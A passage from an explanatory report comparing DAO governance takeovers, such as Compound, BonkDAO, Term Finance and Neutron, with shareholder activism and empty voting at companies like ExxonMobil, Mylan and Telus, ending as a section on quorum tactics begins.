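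On 2 March, three large exchanges committed more than 42 million tokens to voting. With their support, Sun's side voted out all 20 of the leading operators and restored its own voting power (The Block's *Tron takeover?*). The takeover took less than an hour, and the original community eventually left the blockchain, according to Li, Palanisamy and colleagues (2023), in *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?*

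Two of the exchanges, Binance and Huobi, denied being bribed and withdrew their votes soon afterward, as The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020) reported. By then the takeover had succeeded. Counting holdings from an earlier date might not have prevented it, because exchanges routinely hold large numbers of tokens for their customers. A waiting period before newly committed tokens could vote would at least have given the community time to object. Blame is also harder to assign than in the Beanstalk attack, because the community had first taken away the voting rights of tokens that Sun had bought.

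### MKR and COMP, 2022

Sun was also at the center of two disputes in early 2022, this time over ordinary loans. In January, he allegedly borrowed a large amount of MKR to influence a MakerDAO poll about TUSD, a stablecoin in which he reportedly had a business interest. According to Feichtinger and colleagues, he returned the tokens without voting after other people noticed.

In February, Sun's wallet borrowed 99,000 COMP, Compound's governance token, worth more than $13 million, and later sent slightly more COMP than that to the exchange Binance. The next day, an address that had received COMP from Binance proposed that Compound accept TUSD as collateral. CoinDesk (2022) reported that nobody could definitively prove the address was his. Sun did not deny borrowing COMP, but said he had discussed it with Compound's team first (AMBCrypto's *Justin Sun lands in fresh controversy, accused of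 ‘Governance attack’*). Compound's founder disputed that the loan was an attack, and pointed out that members had two days to respond before voting began.

Compound's rules expressly allowed people to borrow COMP, and an earlier proposal backed by borrowed tokens had passed with broad support, according to Tally's newsletter. This time many members objected to the borrowing and to the lack of public discussion beforehand, and the proposal failed. A snapshot would not have excluded the tokens from either loan, since both loans could last for days. But their length also gave people time to notice them, and in both cases someone warned others before the borrowed tokens had decided anything.

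## Why do bought votes still take over DAOs?

Snapshots stop flash loans, but they don't stop people from buying tokens. Feichtinger and colleagues published a catalogue of 28 incidents in 2024, and control of tokens was the most common element, playing a part in 14 of them. Buyers have taken over several more projects in 2026.

### The catalogue of 28 incidents

The catalogue groups incidents by what the attacker exploited. Fourteen involved token control, in which the attacker bought or borrowed tokens to win a vote, or already held them. Four involved bribery, in which the attacker paid for votes without acquiring the tokens. At Venus, for example, the proposer had promised supporters governance tokens worth $29 million before the veto holder canceled the proposal.

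Nine incidents exploited people's habits or the websites they vote through. In May 2023, members of Tornado Cash, a service that makes blockchain payments harder to trace, approved a proposal that closely resembled one they had passed before, and its author gained control of the DAO. Another nine exploited software faults. At the music service Audius, a flaw let an attacker take tokens worth $6.1 million in 2022, and a response team used the same flaw to regain control within hours. The four counts add up to 36 because eight incidents used more than one method.

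These incidents are not a representative sample. The researchers searched papers, audits, news reports, blog posts and tweets, and asked experts, so an incident had to attract attention to be included. Thefts from tiny or abandoned DAOs and failed attempts that nobody wrote about may be missing. Not everything on the list is an attack. It includes the fault in Tally's voting website and an episode in which the exchange Binance delegated its customers' Uniswap tokens, by accident according to Binance. The list also can't show how likely an attack is, because it doesn't count the DAOs that voted for years without trouble.

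Pahari and colleagues counted ten token-acquisition attacks. Their count probably excludes cases such as Synthetify and Tornado Cash, because they attribute spam and disguised proposals to members' carelessness rather than to the voting rules. Those two causes are hard to separate, since a rule that works only when members are careful will fail once they stop paying attention.

### Synthetify, 2023

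Synthetify was a finance project on the Solana blockchain. The buyer who took over its inactive DAO held more tokens than anyone else and was the only voter. Press reports cited by Feichtinger and colleagues put the loss at $230,000.

More than 20 spam proposals over two months had given members plenty of warning, but nobody except the attacker voted on any of them. Each vote lasted seven days. A longer voting period would hardly have helped, since no other members had come back to vote in those two months.

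Synthetify is a much better example of an unattended vote than Beanstalk, where the attacker would have won even if every member had voted. Synthetify's other holders might not have had enough tokens to win, but a single attentive holder would have had a week to find allies. The rules didn't require anyone but the attacker to vote, and nobody cancelled the result.

### Indexed Finance, 2023

In November 2023, members of Indexed Finance narrowly outvoted the first attempt to take over the DAO, but they could have stopped it more easily. The buyer had sold the tokens before voting ended, and the DAO's rules let anyone cancel a proposal whose author no longer held enough tokens, but nobody cancelled this one.

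Members expected another attempt, so they proposed moving the DAO's assets to a program that nobody controlled, which would have put the assets permanently out of everyone's reach. The next day a second buyer appeared, with more tokens than the opponents could match. But the members' proposal was older and would take effect first. The buyer also couldn't use the new tokens to vote on that proposal, because voting had started before the buyer acquired them.

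The members could therefore ensure the buyer got nothing only by giving up everything themselves. Neither side wanted that, so they negotiated through messages attached to blockchain transactions. The buyer withdrew the proposal in return for about $10,000, paid through escrow. The DAO then transferred control of its assets to a wallet that former contributors operate jointly.

Feichtinger and colleagues attribute the outcome to luck and unorthodox proposals. The first buyer had bought too few tokens, and the members made their own proposal just in time. If the members had waited until the second buyer appeared, that buyer could have won both votes. The settlement saved most of the assets but also paid someone for threatening to take them.

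A similar sequence ended worse at Build Finance in February 2022. Somebody warned members in the DAO's chat group about a takeover proposal, and they voted it down. A second proposal the next day went unnoticed and passed, and the attacker made about $470,000. Members had to notice every attempt, because defeating one proposal did not protect them from the next.

### Compound, 2024

In July 2024, a group of large token holders at Compound won a vote on a proposal after members had rejected two earlier versions. Pahari and colleagues found that 563,591 of the 682,191 supporting votes arrived in the last 34 minutes. Until then the proposal had about 118,600 votes in favor, and the final count against it was more than 632,000. A member who checked the running total earlier that day would probably have seen the proposal losing badly.

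The group had received about 564,000 tokens through exchanges over the previous four months and borrowed another 118,000 from Compound's own lending service. People on the DAO's forum suspected that it held around 325,000, less than half the actual total. Opponents could therefore have underestimated the danger even if they expected a late surge.

The group held 681,879 tokens, almost exactly the number of votes in favor, so hardly anyone outside the group can have supported the proposal. The match is less striking if the researchers identified the group partly by how it voted. The borrowed tokens also appear to have decided the vote, since they were more than twice the margin of victory.

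Pahari and colleagues call this an attack, but another interpretation is that large holders used votes they had lawfully bought. Anyone could buy or borrow Compound's tokens, and nothing prevented holders from resubmitting a rejected proposal or voting near the deadline. Opponents had the same rights, but many holders didn't use them. Similarly, it isn't unusual for a shareholder to buy shares before the record date and vote on the last day.

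This account is hard to fault on procedure, at least for the tokens that the group had paid for and could lose money on, but it is weaker as a defense of the result. Voters outside the group opposed the proposal almost unanimously, and people on the forum strongly disliked it. This is good evidence that the proposal went against the wishes of the members who were paying attention, but weaker evidence about everyone else. Compound's case remains more debatable than one in which a buyer empties a treasury.

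Compound had no veto holder at the time, but members later voted to appoint one. Pahari and colleagues think a veto would have been justified in July and that the prospect of one would have discouraged the attempt. But the veto holder would have had to overrule a valid majority on a question that two large groups of voters disputed.

### Voting at the last minute

Vote sniping means voting so late that others have no time to respond. People who hadn't voted because the running total showed their side comfortably ahead then have only minutes to reconsider. Feichtinger and colleagues cite research that found vote sniping is common in DAOs and tends to lower the price of the governance token.

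Compound's snapshot offered no protection because the group already had its votes when voting opened. It may even have hurt the opponents, since holders who had not delegated their tokens by then could no longer do so in time for this vote. Only people with unused votes could still help the opponents, and they had at most 34 minutes to notice.

Of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues examined, four had rules against late surges of votes. On the last day of voting, Lido accepts only votes against a proposal. Angle, Origin and Frax extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late. The researchers think that either measure would probably have defeated the Compound proposal. Lido's rule is harder for a buyer to get around, because the buyer cannot answer late opposition with more votes. But opponents can also use the last day to mount a surprise vote against a proposal that most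 voters want.

DAOs could also deal with the problem by hiding the running total until voting ends. People would no longer skip voting because their side seemed safe, and early votes couldn't sway those who like to back a winner. Of the 48 DAOs, only Illuvium did this, by encrypting votes on an outside platform. Doing the same on a blockchain can be expensive.

### BonkDAO and the summer of 2026

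According to Blockaid's *Governance Takeovers*, attackers took over at least seven blockchain projects between 9 June and 6 August 2026, with combined losses of about $22 million. Most of the losses came from a single case. Blockaid sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in making them seem common.

That case was BonkDAO, which manages community funds for BONK, a memecoin (a token people buy mostly for fun or speculation). At the end of June, someone submitted a proposal that looked like a reward for members who voted yes but actually moved money out of the treasury. The proposer spent about $4.4 million on tokens, cast almost all the votes and received roughly $20 million on 6 July.

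BonkDAO's quorum was 1% of all tokens, so the buyer could meet it alone. Members had about six days to read the proposal, but it took effect as soon as it passed, so nobody had a chance to cancel it after the vote. The BONK team later traced the exchange wallets behind the purchases and began trying to recover the money.

Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) gives slightly different figures, with about $4 million spent and 4.43 trillion BONK taken, worth about $20.5 million at market prices. Selling that many tokens would probably push the price down, so the attacker may have gained less than $20 million.

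In a smaller case that June, someone bought just over half the supply of a token called Token of Power and used the votes to create 10 billion new tokens, which sold for about $1.59 million. The DAO let voters create new tokens, and their decision to do so took effect immediately.

In July, an attacker took control of software upgrades at BarnBridge, a finance project, with voting power worth about $600. Years earlier, users had given BarnBridge's software permission to move their digital dollars, and most had probably forgotten doing so. The attacker used those permissions to take about $777,000 from roughly 50 wallets. The money came from users' own wallets, not from a shared treasury, and the victims may never have held a vote in the organization.

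Flash loans were also still in use. Blockaid reports that the Unicly attacker borrowed votes for a single block, more than four years after the Beanstalk attack.

### Term Finance, August 2026

On 23 August 2026, an attacker took about $8.5 million from Term Finance, a lending service. The money was in vaults, which pool customers' deposits and invest them automatically. According to Sentora's *Governance as an Attack Surface*, which cites three security firms, the attacker bought a controlling share of a vault governance token that few people held, then used the votes to authorize withdrawals. The failure was in giving such a thinly held token authority over customers' money, not in the software.

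The attacker reportedly paid about $951 for the votes. That figure comes from a Crypto News story summarized in Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M after attacker buys control* (2026), not from the company, so it may be wrong. But even if the votes cost a hundred times more, the total was still under $100,000, or little more than 1% of the $8.5 million taken.

Term Labs, the company behind the service, stopped accepting deposits into its Meta Vaults and revoked the governance roles. These steps limited further damage but did not recover the $8.5 million. Existing customers could still withdraw.

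### Neutron and the Cosmos Hub halt, September 2026

Neutron, a blockchain that hosted other projects' financial applications, went into maintenance mode in June 2026. On 22 September, someone spent about $20,200 on its governance tokens and won a vote to take control of two of those applications, Astroport and Drop. Their contracts held about $9.5 million, according to White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*.

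The security firm GoPlus estimated that the tokens protecting Neutron's voting system were worth about $113,000, while a vote could give access to about $9.4 million in assets. Applications such as Astroport and Drop relied on a multi-signature wallet, which requires several people to approve a change, but a vote of the whole blockchain could override it, according to the Russian security news report *Купить власть за $20000 и украсть миллионы. Крипторынок накрыла серия атак* (Antipov, 2026). Their users therefore depended on a voting system that they may have had no reason to follow.

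Neutron's other weakness was that it counted tokens bought after voting opened. The attacker committed the tokens minutes before an expedited vote closed, according to Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (2026). At Compound, by contrast, the late votes came from tokens the group already held. A snapshot taken before voting opened would have excluded the Neutron attacker's tokens, and voters would at least have known how many votes they had to beat.

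Neutron's operators paused the network, which trapped an estimated $5 million there. The attacker had already moved some of the money to the Cosmos Hub, a connected blockchain, so the validators who process the Hub's transactions stopped that network too, for 24 hours and 48 minutes. *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* (Toon, 2026) quotes the Hub's statement that it "was not exploited" and that only assets moved from Neutron were affected.

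During the halt, the validators arranged to move the attacker's ATOM, the Hub's own currency, to a wallet they control jointly, so it could be returned. Antipov gives the amount as 1,227,121 ATOM, worth a little over $2.2 million. White gives it as 1.73 million, but Toon and Whale Alert support the lower figure. The attacker kept about $1.8 million, roughly a fifth of the assets affected.

This was the most successful recovery of the 2026 cases, but few DAOs can expect a whole blockchain to stop for them. The recovery also kept people with no connection to Neutron from using the Hub for a day, and it showed that a small group could take assets from an address without its owner's consent. Most Ethereum users accepted something similar in 2016, when they rewrote the blockchain's history to undo the theft from The DAO. Others objected and kept the original version running as Ethereum Classic.

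### Who was behind the attacks, and did they use AI?

The Neutron proposal's title, "AI Agent Takeover," is its only connection to AI in the accounts by Antipov, Toon and White. Antipov writes that the proposal looked like an experiment with AI, but none of the three reports that an AI agent wrote it, bought the tokens or cast the votes. An attacker could have chosen the title as a joke or a disguise.

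Blockaid does not report AI use in the summer's takeovers either. It doesn't name the attackers at BonkDAO, Token of Power or BarnBridge, although the exchange wallets that the BONK team traced could eventually lead to a person. White and Toon don't name the Neutron attacker, and the accounts of the Term attack don't name its attacker.

The speed and timing of the attacks don't show whether AI agents were involved, because a person can buy tokens a few minutes before a deadline, and traders have used simple programs to act at chosen moments for years. Since a blockchain records only addresses, investigators would need other evidence, such as the operator's records or a confession. Without it, these cases show what vote buyers can do, but not whether any of the buyers were AI agents.

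### Why votes can cost less than what they control

Most token holders can't exchange their tokens for a share of the treasury whenever they like. If they could, a token would rarely cost much less than its share, because people would buy cheap tokens and redeem them. In 2022, Yam Finance tokens traded at $0.11, although each one's share of the treasury was worth $0.25. That July, someone tried to take control of the treasury, then worth $3.1 million, with a misleading proposal. The team behind Yam canceled the proposal after a warning.

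Yam's members had voted only days earlier, in a poll outside the blockchain, to let holders redeem their tokens. The team called for another vote, and a binding proposal allowing redemption passed a few months later. DigixDAO's members went further and voted to dissolve the organization and return its ether, which was worth more than the tokens, to all token holders. Both decisions distributed common property, but neither was capture because every holder could receive a proportional share.

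Low turnout makes control even cheaper, because a buyer has to outvote only the holders who take part. Even if the token is fairly priced, the tokens used to vote could be worth far less than the treasury they protect.

In 2024, Feichtinger and colleagues compared the treasuries of 26 DAOs with the value of their delegated tokens. Treasuries were fairly often worth more than all the delegated tokens, but rarely when the DAO's own tokens were excluded from the treasury. The researchers expected those tokens to matter less to an attacker because their price would fall after an attack. But BonkDAO's attacker took BONK, the DAO's own token, which suggests that such holdings can still attract attackers.

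The researchers also checked how many tokens were for sale on the two largest decentralized exchanges, where software handles trades instead of a company. Only two DAOs had more tokens for sale there than voters had cast on average in recent votes, and none had enough to exceed all the delegated votes. This is somewhat reassuring, but the count leaves out tokens on centralized exchanges, which supplied most of the tokens used in the Compound vote.

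The mismatch can be even larger when votes control other people's money. Governance token holders didn't own the deposits at Term or the assets in Neutron's applications and couldn't lawfully profit from taking them, so there was little reason for the token price to reflect their value. A bank's shares may also be worth much less than its customers' deposits, but the law doesn't let shareholders vote to take those deposits. The software at Term and Neutron had no rule to stop token holders from doing the equivalent.

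### Who notices, and whether they can act

Members sometimes notice an attack in time to stop it. Months before the attack on BonkDAO, a nearly identical proposal targeted a token issued through Reserve, another blockchain project. Hypernative says voters rejected it within 24 hours. The firm is not a neutral source, because it counts this as a success for one of its own customers. Still, the comparison suggests that an attentive organization can defeat the same kind of proposal.

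The person who notices a suspicious proposal may also be an outsider. In August 2026, Binance said its security team had detected such a proposal at a DAO with a treasury of about $1.2 million, less than 48 hours before it could take effect. *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the exchange helped to stop it. An exchange is well placed to notice unusual activity in a token, but it has no duty to watch every DAO.

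Small and declining projects are the least likely to have someone watching their votes. Feichtinger and colleagues found that smaller DAOs tended to be at greater risk and often lacked the resources to defend themselves. Synthetify's members had left, and Neutron was in maintenance mode. White reports in *Abracadabra proposes winding down after string of hacks* that only two wallets voted on a proposal to shut down Abracadabra, another declining project.

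Even when members notice a proposal, they cannot stop it if the buyer has more votes and the software carries out the result automatically. Indexed Finance's members understood what the second buyer was doing but could not outvote them. Compound's members argued about the same proposal through two votes before losing the third.

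## Do shareholder campaigns show that small stakes can capture companies?

In May 2021 Engine No. 1, a little-known investment firm, won three of the 12 seats on the board of the oil company ExxonMobil while owning about 0.02% of its shares. It had almost no votes of its own, whereas the buyers who took over DAOs had to hold more votes than the people who turned out against them. The voting figures are only weak evidence for the lesson often drawn from Engine No. 1's victory, that a tiny investor can take over a giant company.

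### How an activist wins board seats

An activist investor buys shares in a company to change how its directors run it. It usually begins by pressing them in private. If they refuse, it can nominate its own candidates before a deadline in the company's rules, then campaign for other shareholders' proxies through letters, a website and meetings with large investors. Many of those investors consult Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, two firms that recommend how to vote at company meetings.

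The candidates with the most votes fill the seats, so an activist with a small stake has to persuade the owners of many other shares.

Since 2022, both sides in a contested American board election have had to use a universal proxy card, which lists all the candidates. Shareholders voting by proxy can now back one challenger and otherwise vote for the company's candidates, whereas before they normally had to choose between two rival cards. Saffari (2026) writes in *2026 Proxy Season Review* that the universal card has made it "nearly impossible" to win a majority of the board in a vote, but easier to win a single seat.

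### Engine No. 1 and ExxonMobil

Engine No. 1 argued that Exxon was responding too weakly to climate change, putting shareholders' money at risk. It nominated four people with experience in oil and gas or renewable energy, according to ThinkAdvisor's *BlackRock and Vanguard Played Key Roles in Exxon's Shareholder Proxy Vote* (2021). Exxon dismissed them as unqualified, and the two sides fought for five months, Argus Media reported.

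Large investors took Engine No. 1's side early. Fortune (2021) reported that the British investment manager Legal & General and several of the biggest American pension funds, including those for California's public employees and teachers, publicly backed the campaign. ISS recommended three of the four candidates and Glass Lewis recommended two, according to *Was the Exxon Fight a Bellwether?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021).

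The largest fund managers then split their votes between the two sides. BlackRock supported three of Engine No. 1's candidates and Vanguard two, and Skadden's *What the Exxon Mobil Shareholder Votes Mean* (2021) reports that State Street also backed at least two. BlackRock apparently wanted some new directors without replacing management. It said it was "concerned about Exxon's strategic direction," but voted to keep the chief executive, Darren Woods, on the board, according to Bloomberg Government's *Exxon CEO Is Dealt Stinging Setback at Hands of New Activist*.

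ExxonMobil (2021) published a preliminary count showing that shareholders had elected Gregory Goff and Kaisa Hietala and rejected Anders Runevad. The result for the fourth candidate, Alexander Karsner, was too close to call. About a week later, an updated count showed that he had also won a seat.

Karsner received about 1,218 million votes. Douglas Oberhelman, the Exxon candidate who came closest to winning a seat, received about 1,145 million. The gap was 72.7 million votes, or 1.7% of all Exxon's shares. Engine No. 1 owned roughly 850,000 shares, so fewer than one in a thousand of Karsner's votes could have come from its own stake. BlackRock's 6.6% stake was nearly four times the gap.

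### Did absent shareholders make the difference?

Engine No. 1 won mainly because investors with far more shares paid attention and agreed with it. These were professional investors who had heard both sides for months and could have said no, as most of them did to Runevad. By contrast, the attacker at Synthetify was the only voter and needed nobody else's agreement.

Low turnout may still have decided the third seat. Individual (retail) investors reportedly owned 40% of Exxon, and Skadden notes that they usually support management. Many of them don't vote. Suppose the owners of 20% of all shares didn't vote in 2021. If they had voted and preferred Oberhelman to Karsner by 55% to 45%, Oberhelman would have gained a net 2% of all shares, enough to change the result. Nobody knows how they would have voted, and the other two Engine No. 1 candidates won by wider margins.

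Even with the third seat, Engine No. 1 had not captured Exxon. Its candidates held a quarter of the board, so the nine other directors could outvote them on anything, and all 12 owed duties to the company as a whole. The board also does not seem to regret their election. Five years later it nominated Hietala and Karsner for reelection, according to ExxonMobil's *Summary of 2026 Proxy Voting Results* (2026), and its 12 candidates received 97.7% of the votes on average.

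### Most activists now win seats without a vote

Activist campaigns are still common, but few now end in a shareholder vote like Exxon's. Lazard's *Review of Shareholder Activism* (2026) counted 184 new campaigns worldwide in the first half of 2026, the busiest six months on record. Of the 98 campaigns in Saffari's review that concluded in 2026, only six went to a shareholder vote. Activists gained 58 board seats, 57 of them through settlements, in which the company agrees to appoint new directors and the activist drops its campaign.

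Other counts differ in size but also show that settlements are common. Activists won 85 seats at American companies in the first half of 2026, 84 of them by settlement, according to figures from the data company Diligent cited by Governance Intelligence. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2025 Review of Shareholder Activism* (2026) reports that American companies reached a record 52 settlements in 2025, and that more of them than before came without a public campaign first.

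Most campaigns win no board seats. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Shareholder Activism Approaching the 2026 Midpoint* (2026) found that about 17% of the year's campaigns had produced seats, down from about 27% at the same point in 2025. Some of the others may still win seats, and not every activist wants one. Many want the company to sell a business or merge with a rival.

A settlement can put an activist's candidates on the board before shareholders vote on them, and a board might agree to a bad appointment to avoid an expensive fight. But it has little reason to give in to an activist whom the large investors would obviously reject, so those investors' opinions matter even when they never vote. The appointees are also usually a minority of the board, and shareholders can vote on them at a later annual meeting.

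Activists seem to look for companies whose shareholders are unhappy, which is not the same as inattentive. Most listed American companies hold a regular advisory vote on executive pay. According to Saffari, companies that lost that vote in 2025 were about two and a half times as likely as others to attract an activist afterward. An investor who wants allies has good reason to choose a company whose owners have already complained, while a vote buyer who wants to go unnoticed would do better at a company where nobody has complained for years.

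### Voting without a stake in the company

Engine No. 1 wanted the shares to rise in value, as other owners did, but not every investor with votes does. Hu and Black (2006), in *The New Vote Buying*, explain why company law generally ties votes to economic ownership. The tie gives owners a reason to vote well, lets a buyer who thinks the managers are doing badly buy control and replace them, and lets managers claim to act with the owners' authority. Financial contracts and share lending now make it easy to separate votes from economic ownership.

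Someone who borrows shares over the record date can vote them at the meeting even after returning them, and borrowers of governance tokens have tried something similar. An investor can also own shares and cancel any loss on them with a contract that pays out if their price falls. If the contract is large enough, the investor makes money when the company does badly and may prefer to vote for whatever hurts it most.

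The contracts are usually private, so it is hard to establish how often this happens. Scott (2007) reports that Hu had found more than 20 cases over five years in which investors borrowed or hedged shares to influence a vote. The law professor Jill Fisch told Scott she doubted that the practice was widespread, because it pays only when a vote is binding, as in a merger or a board election, and many shareholder votes are advisory. She also pointed out that ordinary investors hedge against a market crash and don't expect to lose their votes for it.

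#### Perry and Mylan

In 2004 the drugmaker Mylan planned to buy another drugmaker, King Pharmaceuticals, and needed its own shareholders' approval. Perry Corp., a New York investment adviser, stood to profit if the deal went through. It bought nearly 10% of Mylan to vote for the merger, and used financial contracts called swaps so that it would not lose money if Mylan's share price fell.

Perry's interests were therefore very different from those of other Mylan shareholders. If Mylan overpaid for King by $1 billion, Mylan's shareholders would bear the loss and King's would receive the extra money. Because Perry had hedged its Mylan shares, it could vote for the deal at almost any price.

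The companies abandoned the merger in 2005, so Perry's votes never decided it. Four years later, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged Perry with failing to report the purchase on time, although the title of its announcement described a "vote buying scheme" (SEC, 2009). Haas (2009), in *SEC Resolves Empty Voting Action Involving King-Mylan Merger*, explains that Perry had relied on a rule that let some investors wait until 45 days after the end of the year to report a holding above 5%. The SEC argued that an investor trying to influence a merger had to report within ten days.

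The case ended in a settlement and a cease-and-desist order, and it did not establish that empty voting was illegal. Other shareholders could have responded to a 10% holder if they had learned of it in time, for example by voting in greater numbers, and the order protected their chance to do that.

#### Mason and Telus

In February 2012 the Canadian telephone company Telus proposed to convert its non-voting shares into voting shares, one for one. The voting shares had traded at a higher price, and the plan would eliminate the difference. Mason Capital Management, an American hedge fund, arranged its holdings to profit if the plan failed and the difference returned. It held nearly 20% of the votes but hardly any net economic stake in the company, according to an analysis on Mondaq.

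Mason also tried to force a shareholder meeting to vote on its own resolutions. The Supreme Court of British Columbia held that its request was invalid, criticized empty voting and suggested that courts could restrain it. On 12 October 2012 the province's Court of Appeal reversed that decision. It agreed that empty voting was a concern but said that dealing with it was up to regulators or legislators, according to Fasken's *BC Court of Appeal Rules "Empty Voting" Must be Dealt With* (2012). ABlawg's *Empty Voting* (2012) says the appeal court addressed the issue "directly, if inconclusively."

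Mason therefore kept its right to call a meeting but failed to stop the share exchange. Telus's shareholders approved it later that month, and it took effect the following year.

The two cases are better evidence of a motive for capture than of a successful method. Neither fund got the result it wanted, and both faced other large shareholders. But low turnout would have helped them considerably, since 20% of all votes becomes 40% of those cast if the owners of half the shares don't vote. Someone with that many votes and no interest in the company's future would be far more dangerous if the other owners didn't vote.

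### Who benefits when shareholders don't vote

When shareholders don't vote, things usually stay as they are, which mostly helps the current directors. A challenger has to find supporters, while the board already controls the company's mailing list and can spend the company's money on the campaign.

But shareholders who don't vote make it harder for directors to pass a change that needs a majority of all shares rather than of the votes cast. Suppose a merger needs the support of more than 50 million of a company's 100 million shares. If the owners of 45 million shares don't vote, the merger would fail even with 90% of the votes cast, because that is only 49.5 million. The chairman of the Texas Stock Exchange complained in a statement from TXSE (2026) that opponents had counted on "retail silence" to defeat proposals that most voters supported. The exchange had an interest in the question,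 since it hopes to attract companies to Texas and had just welcomed Exxon's decision to move its legal home there.

Most small investors hold shares through a broker, which passes on their voting instructions. When customers sent no instructions, brokers used to vote many of those shares at their own discretion. They can now cast these uninstructed votes only on routine business, such as approving the auditor, and not on the election of directors. The law firm Proskauer notes that these limits, along with lower retail voting, have created difficulties for companies with many small shareholders.

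Uninstructed shares can still make a meeting look better attended than it was, because they count as present if the broker votes them on the auditor, even though their owners have expressed no opinion. ExxonMobil reported in *Your shares, your say* (2025) that retail investors owned nearly 40% of its shares and that only one in four of them voted. If those voters held a quarter of the retail shares, and every institution voted all of its shares, turnout would be about 70%. Yet about 88% of shares were represented at Exxon's annual meeting in May 2026. Part of the difference may be because people with more shares vote more often, and uninstructed shares probably account for another part.

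### ExxonMobil's standing voting instructions

In September 2025 Exxon began offering its retail investors the option to give a standing instruction to vote their shares as the board recommends at every future meeting. Investors can apply the instruction to every vote or exclude contested board elections and major deals such as acquisitions, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Exxon's Retail Voting Program* (2026). Joining is free and voluntary, and participants can override the instruction for a particular vote or leave the program.

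Exxon argued that small investors stay silent because the proposals take too long to read. On 15 September the SEC's staff said in a letter that they would not recommend enforcement action if the company went ahead with standing voting instructions for retail investors, though the letter doesn't stop shareholders from suing. *Skadden Discusses SEC Grant of No-Action Relief for Retail Voting Program*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, points out that the SEC had already asked for comments on standing instructions in 2010.

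Within weeks, two investor groups asked the SEC to withdraw the letter. As You Sow's *Shareholders Ask SEC to Reconsider ExxonMobil Program Locking in Pro-Management Vote* (2025) argues that an instruction covering all future meetings violates an SEC rule on a proxy's authority. A pension fund sued in October, claiming that Exxon wanted to "weaponize retail shareholder apathy," according to Bloomberg Government's *Exxon Mobil Shareholder Sues Board Over Automatic Voting Program* (2025). The fund also alleged that shareholders were giving away their votes without legally required disclosures.

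A second pension fund, for police and firefighters in Boca Raton, Florida, sued on 1 December under both federal and New Jersey law. It objected that participants could not choose to vote automatically against the board (Bloomberg Government's *Exxon Mobil Sued by Pension Over New Automatic Voting System*, 2025). A federal judge in New Jersey has since transferred a police pension fund's case to Texas, finding that it had too weak a connection to New Jersey (Law360's *NJ Judge Sends Exxon Retail Voting Program Suit To Texas*). The ruling did not decide whether the program is lawful.

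By 1 March 2026, more than 100,000 shareholders, together holding more than 3% of Exxon's shares, had joined its board-aligned automatic voting program. New York City's comptroller, who oversees the city's pension investments, proposed that Exxon add other automatic options, which might include voting against the board on everything, according to Bloomberg Government's *NYC Pension Asks Exxon to Alter ‘Self-Interested’ Voting Program* (2026). The proposal's text, in PRI's *Board-Aligned Automatic Voting at Exxon Mobil Corporation*, cites Broadridge's finding that retail investors supported environmental and social proposals more than institutions did in 2025. This makes it less safe to assume that a small shareholder who doesn't vote would have sided with the board.

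At the same meeting, shareholders had to decide whether to move Exxon's legal home from New Jersey to Texas. Wilson objected in *ExxonMobil’s Retail Voting Programme, Texas Redomicile and the Architecture of Shareholder Disempowerment* (2026) that the program would automatically cast participants' votes for the move, even though the governor of Texas had said that the state's law was meant to make it harder to sue directors. Exxon denied any connection between the move and the program in its *Comment on New York City Comptroller’s Politically Motivated Attempt to Mislead Shareholders* (2026).

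Shareholders approved the move with 71.3% support and rejected the comptroller's proposal, which got 23.5%, according to ExxonMobil's *2026 Annual Shareholder Meeting* (2026). The program did not decide either vote. If participants still held about 3% of shares, support without their votes would have been about 70% for the move and about 24% for the comptroller's proposal. The big fund managers mattered much more. Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street together held 22% of Exxon, and the result suggests that at least some of them ignored advice from ISS and Glass Lewis to oppose the move, as Bloomberg Government's *In Exxon's Texas Move, Asset Manager Clout Eclipses Proxy Firms* (2026) argues.

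In a closer contest, 3% could decide the outcome, since it is nearly twice the margin by which Karsner beat Oberhelman. However, participants who left out contested elections would have to vote in those themselves.

The program is a reasonable convenience for shareholders who trust the board and would otherwise not vote. Unlike uninstructed broker votes, their votes reflect a choice they made. But Exxon's shareholders can automate only their support for the board, while investors in Vanguard's funds can choose among several voting policies. As more shareholders join, challengers start their campaigns with a larger bloc of votes already against them.

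### How closely does this resemble an empty DAO vote?

Companies and DAOs have the same basic weakness. People can buy or borrow votes in both, and small holders of shares and tokens tend not to vote, for similar reasons.

Large companies differ from DAOs mainly in who still votes when small holders don't. At a large company, the remaining voters are mostly institutions whose staff follow these contests, some now with help from AI. With 88% of Exxon's shares represented, a shareholder acting alone would need more than 44% of the company to pass a resolution. BonkDAO's attacker needed only 1% of all tokens to meet the quorum and then faced almost no opposition.

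Winning a shareholder vote also brings less immediate power than winning did at BonkDAO, where the vote itself moved the treasury. A successful activist gets directors on the board, but they have to persuade or outvote their colleagues and can be sued if they take the company's money for themselves. Even a majority of the board has to act through officers, banks and lawyers.

The comparison is closer for small or neglected companies. A company with few institutional shareholders may have nobody who studies the candidates, and the recent drop in institutional voting was especially large at companies with low market value. Some companies struggle to get enough votes for ordinary business, so the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger discusses whether Delaware companies with low turnout could copy Exxon's program.

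If a company has 10 million shares and only 40% of them are represented at its meeting, just over 2 million votes can pass an ordinary resolution. An investor with 1.5 million shares, or 15% of the company, needs only about 500,000 more votes. If the company also holds more cash than its shares are worth on the market, as Yam's treasury once did, that stake could be cheap compared with what the board controls.

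The investor would still have to use those votes to win board seats and then get the directors to misuse the money, and could be sued at each step. The investor would also normally have to disclose a stake that large in a listed company. A private company with a few hundred forgotten shareholders may get no such warning. Published counts of activist campaigns are a poor guide to these private companies because they come mostly from banks and advisers whose clients are much larger.

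## How have quorums and thinly attended meetings been used to take control?

The results of the token purchases and shareholder campaigns depended mainly on who held the votes. People can also exploit the quorum. They can stay away so that no decision is valid, as Texas legislators did in 2025. They can lower the number who must take part, as the managers of a failing DAO did in 2026. Or they can carry a decision at a meeting that is valid but nearly empty, as 20 voters in a New Hampshire town did in 2022 when they cut a school budget by more than half.

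### Staying away: the Texas House, 2025

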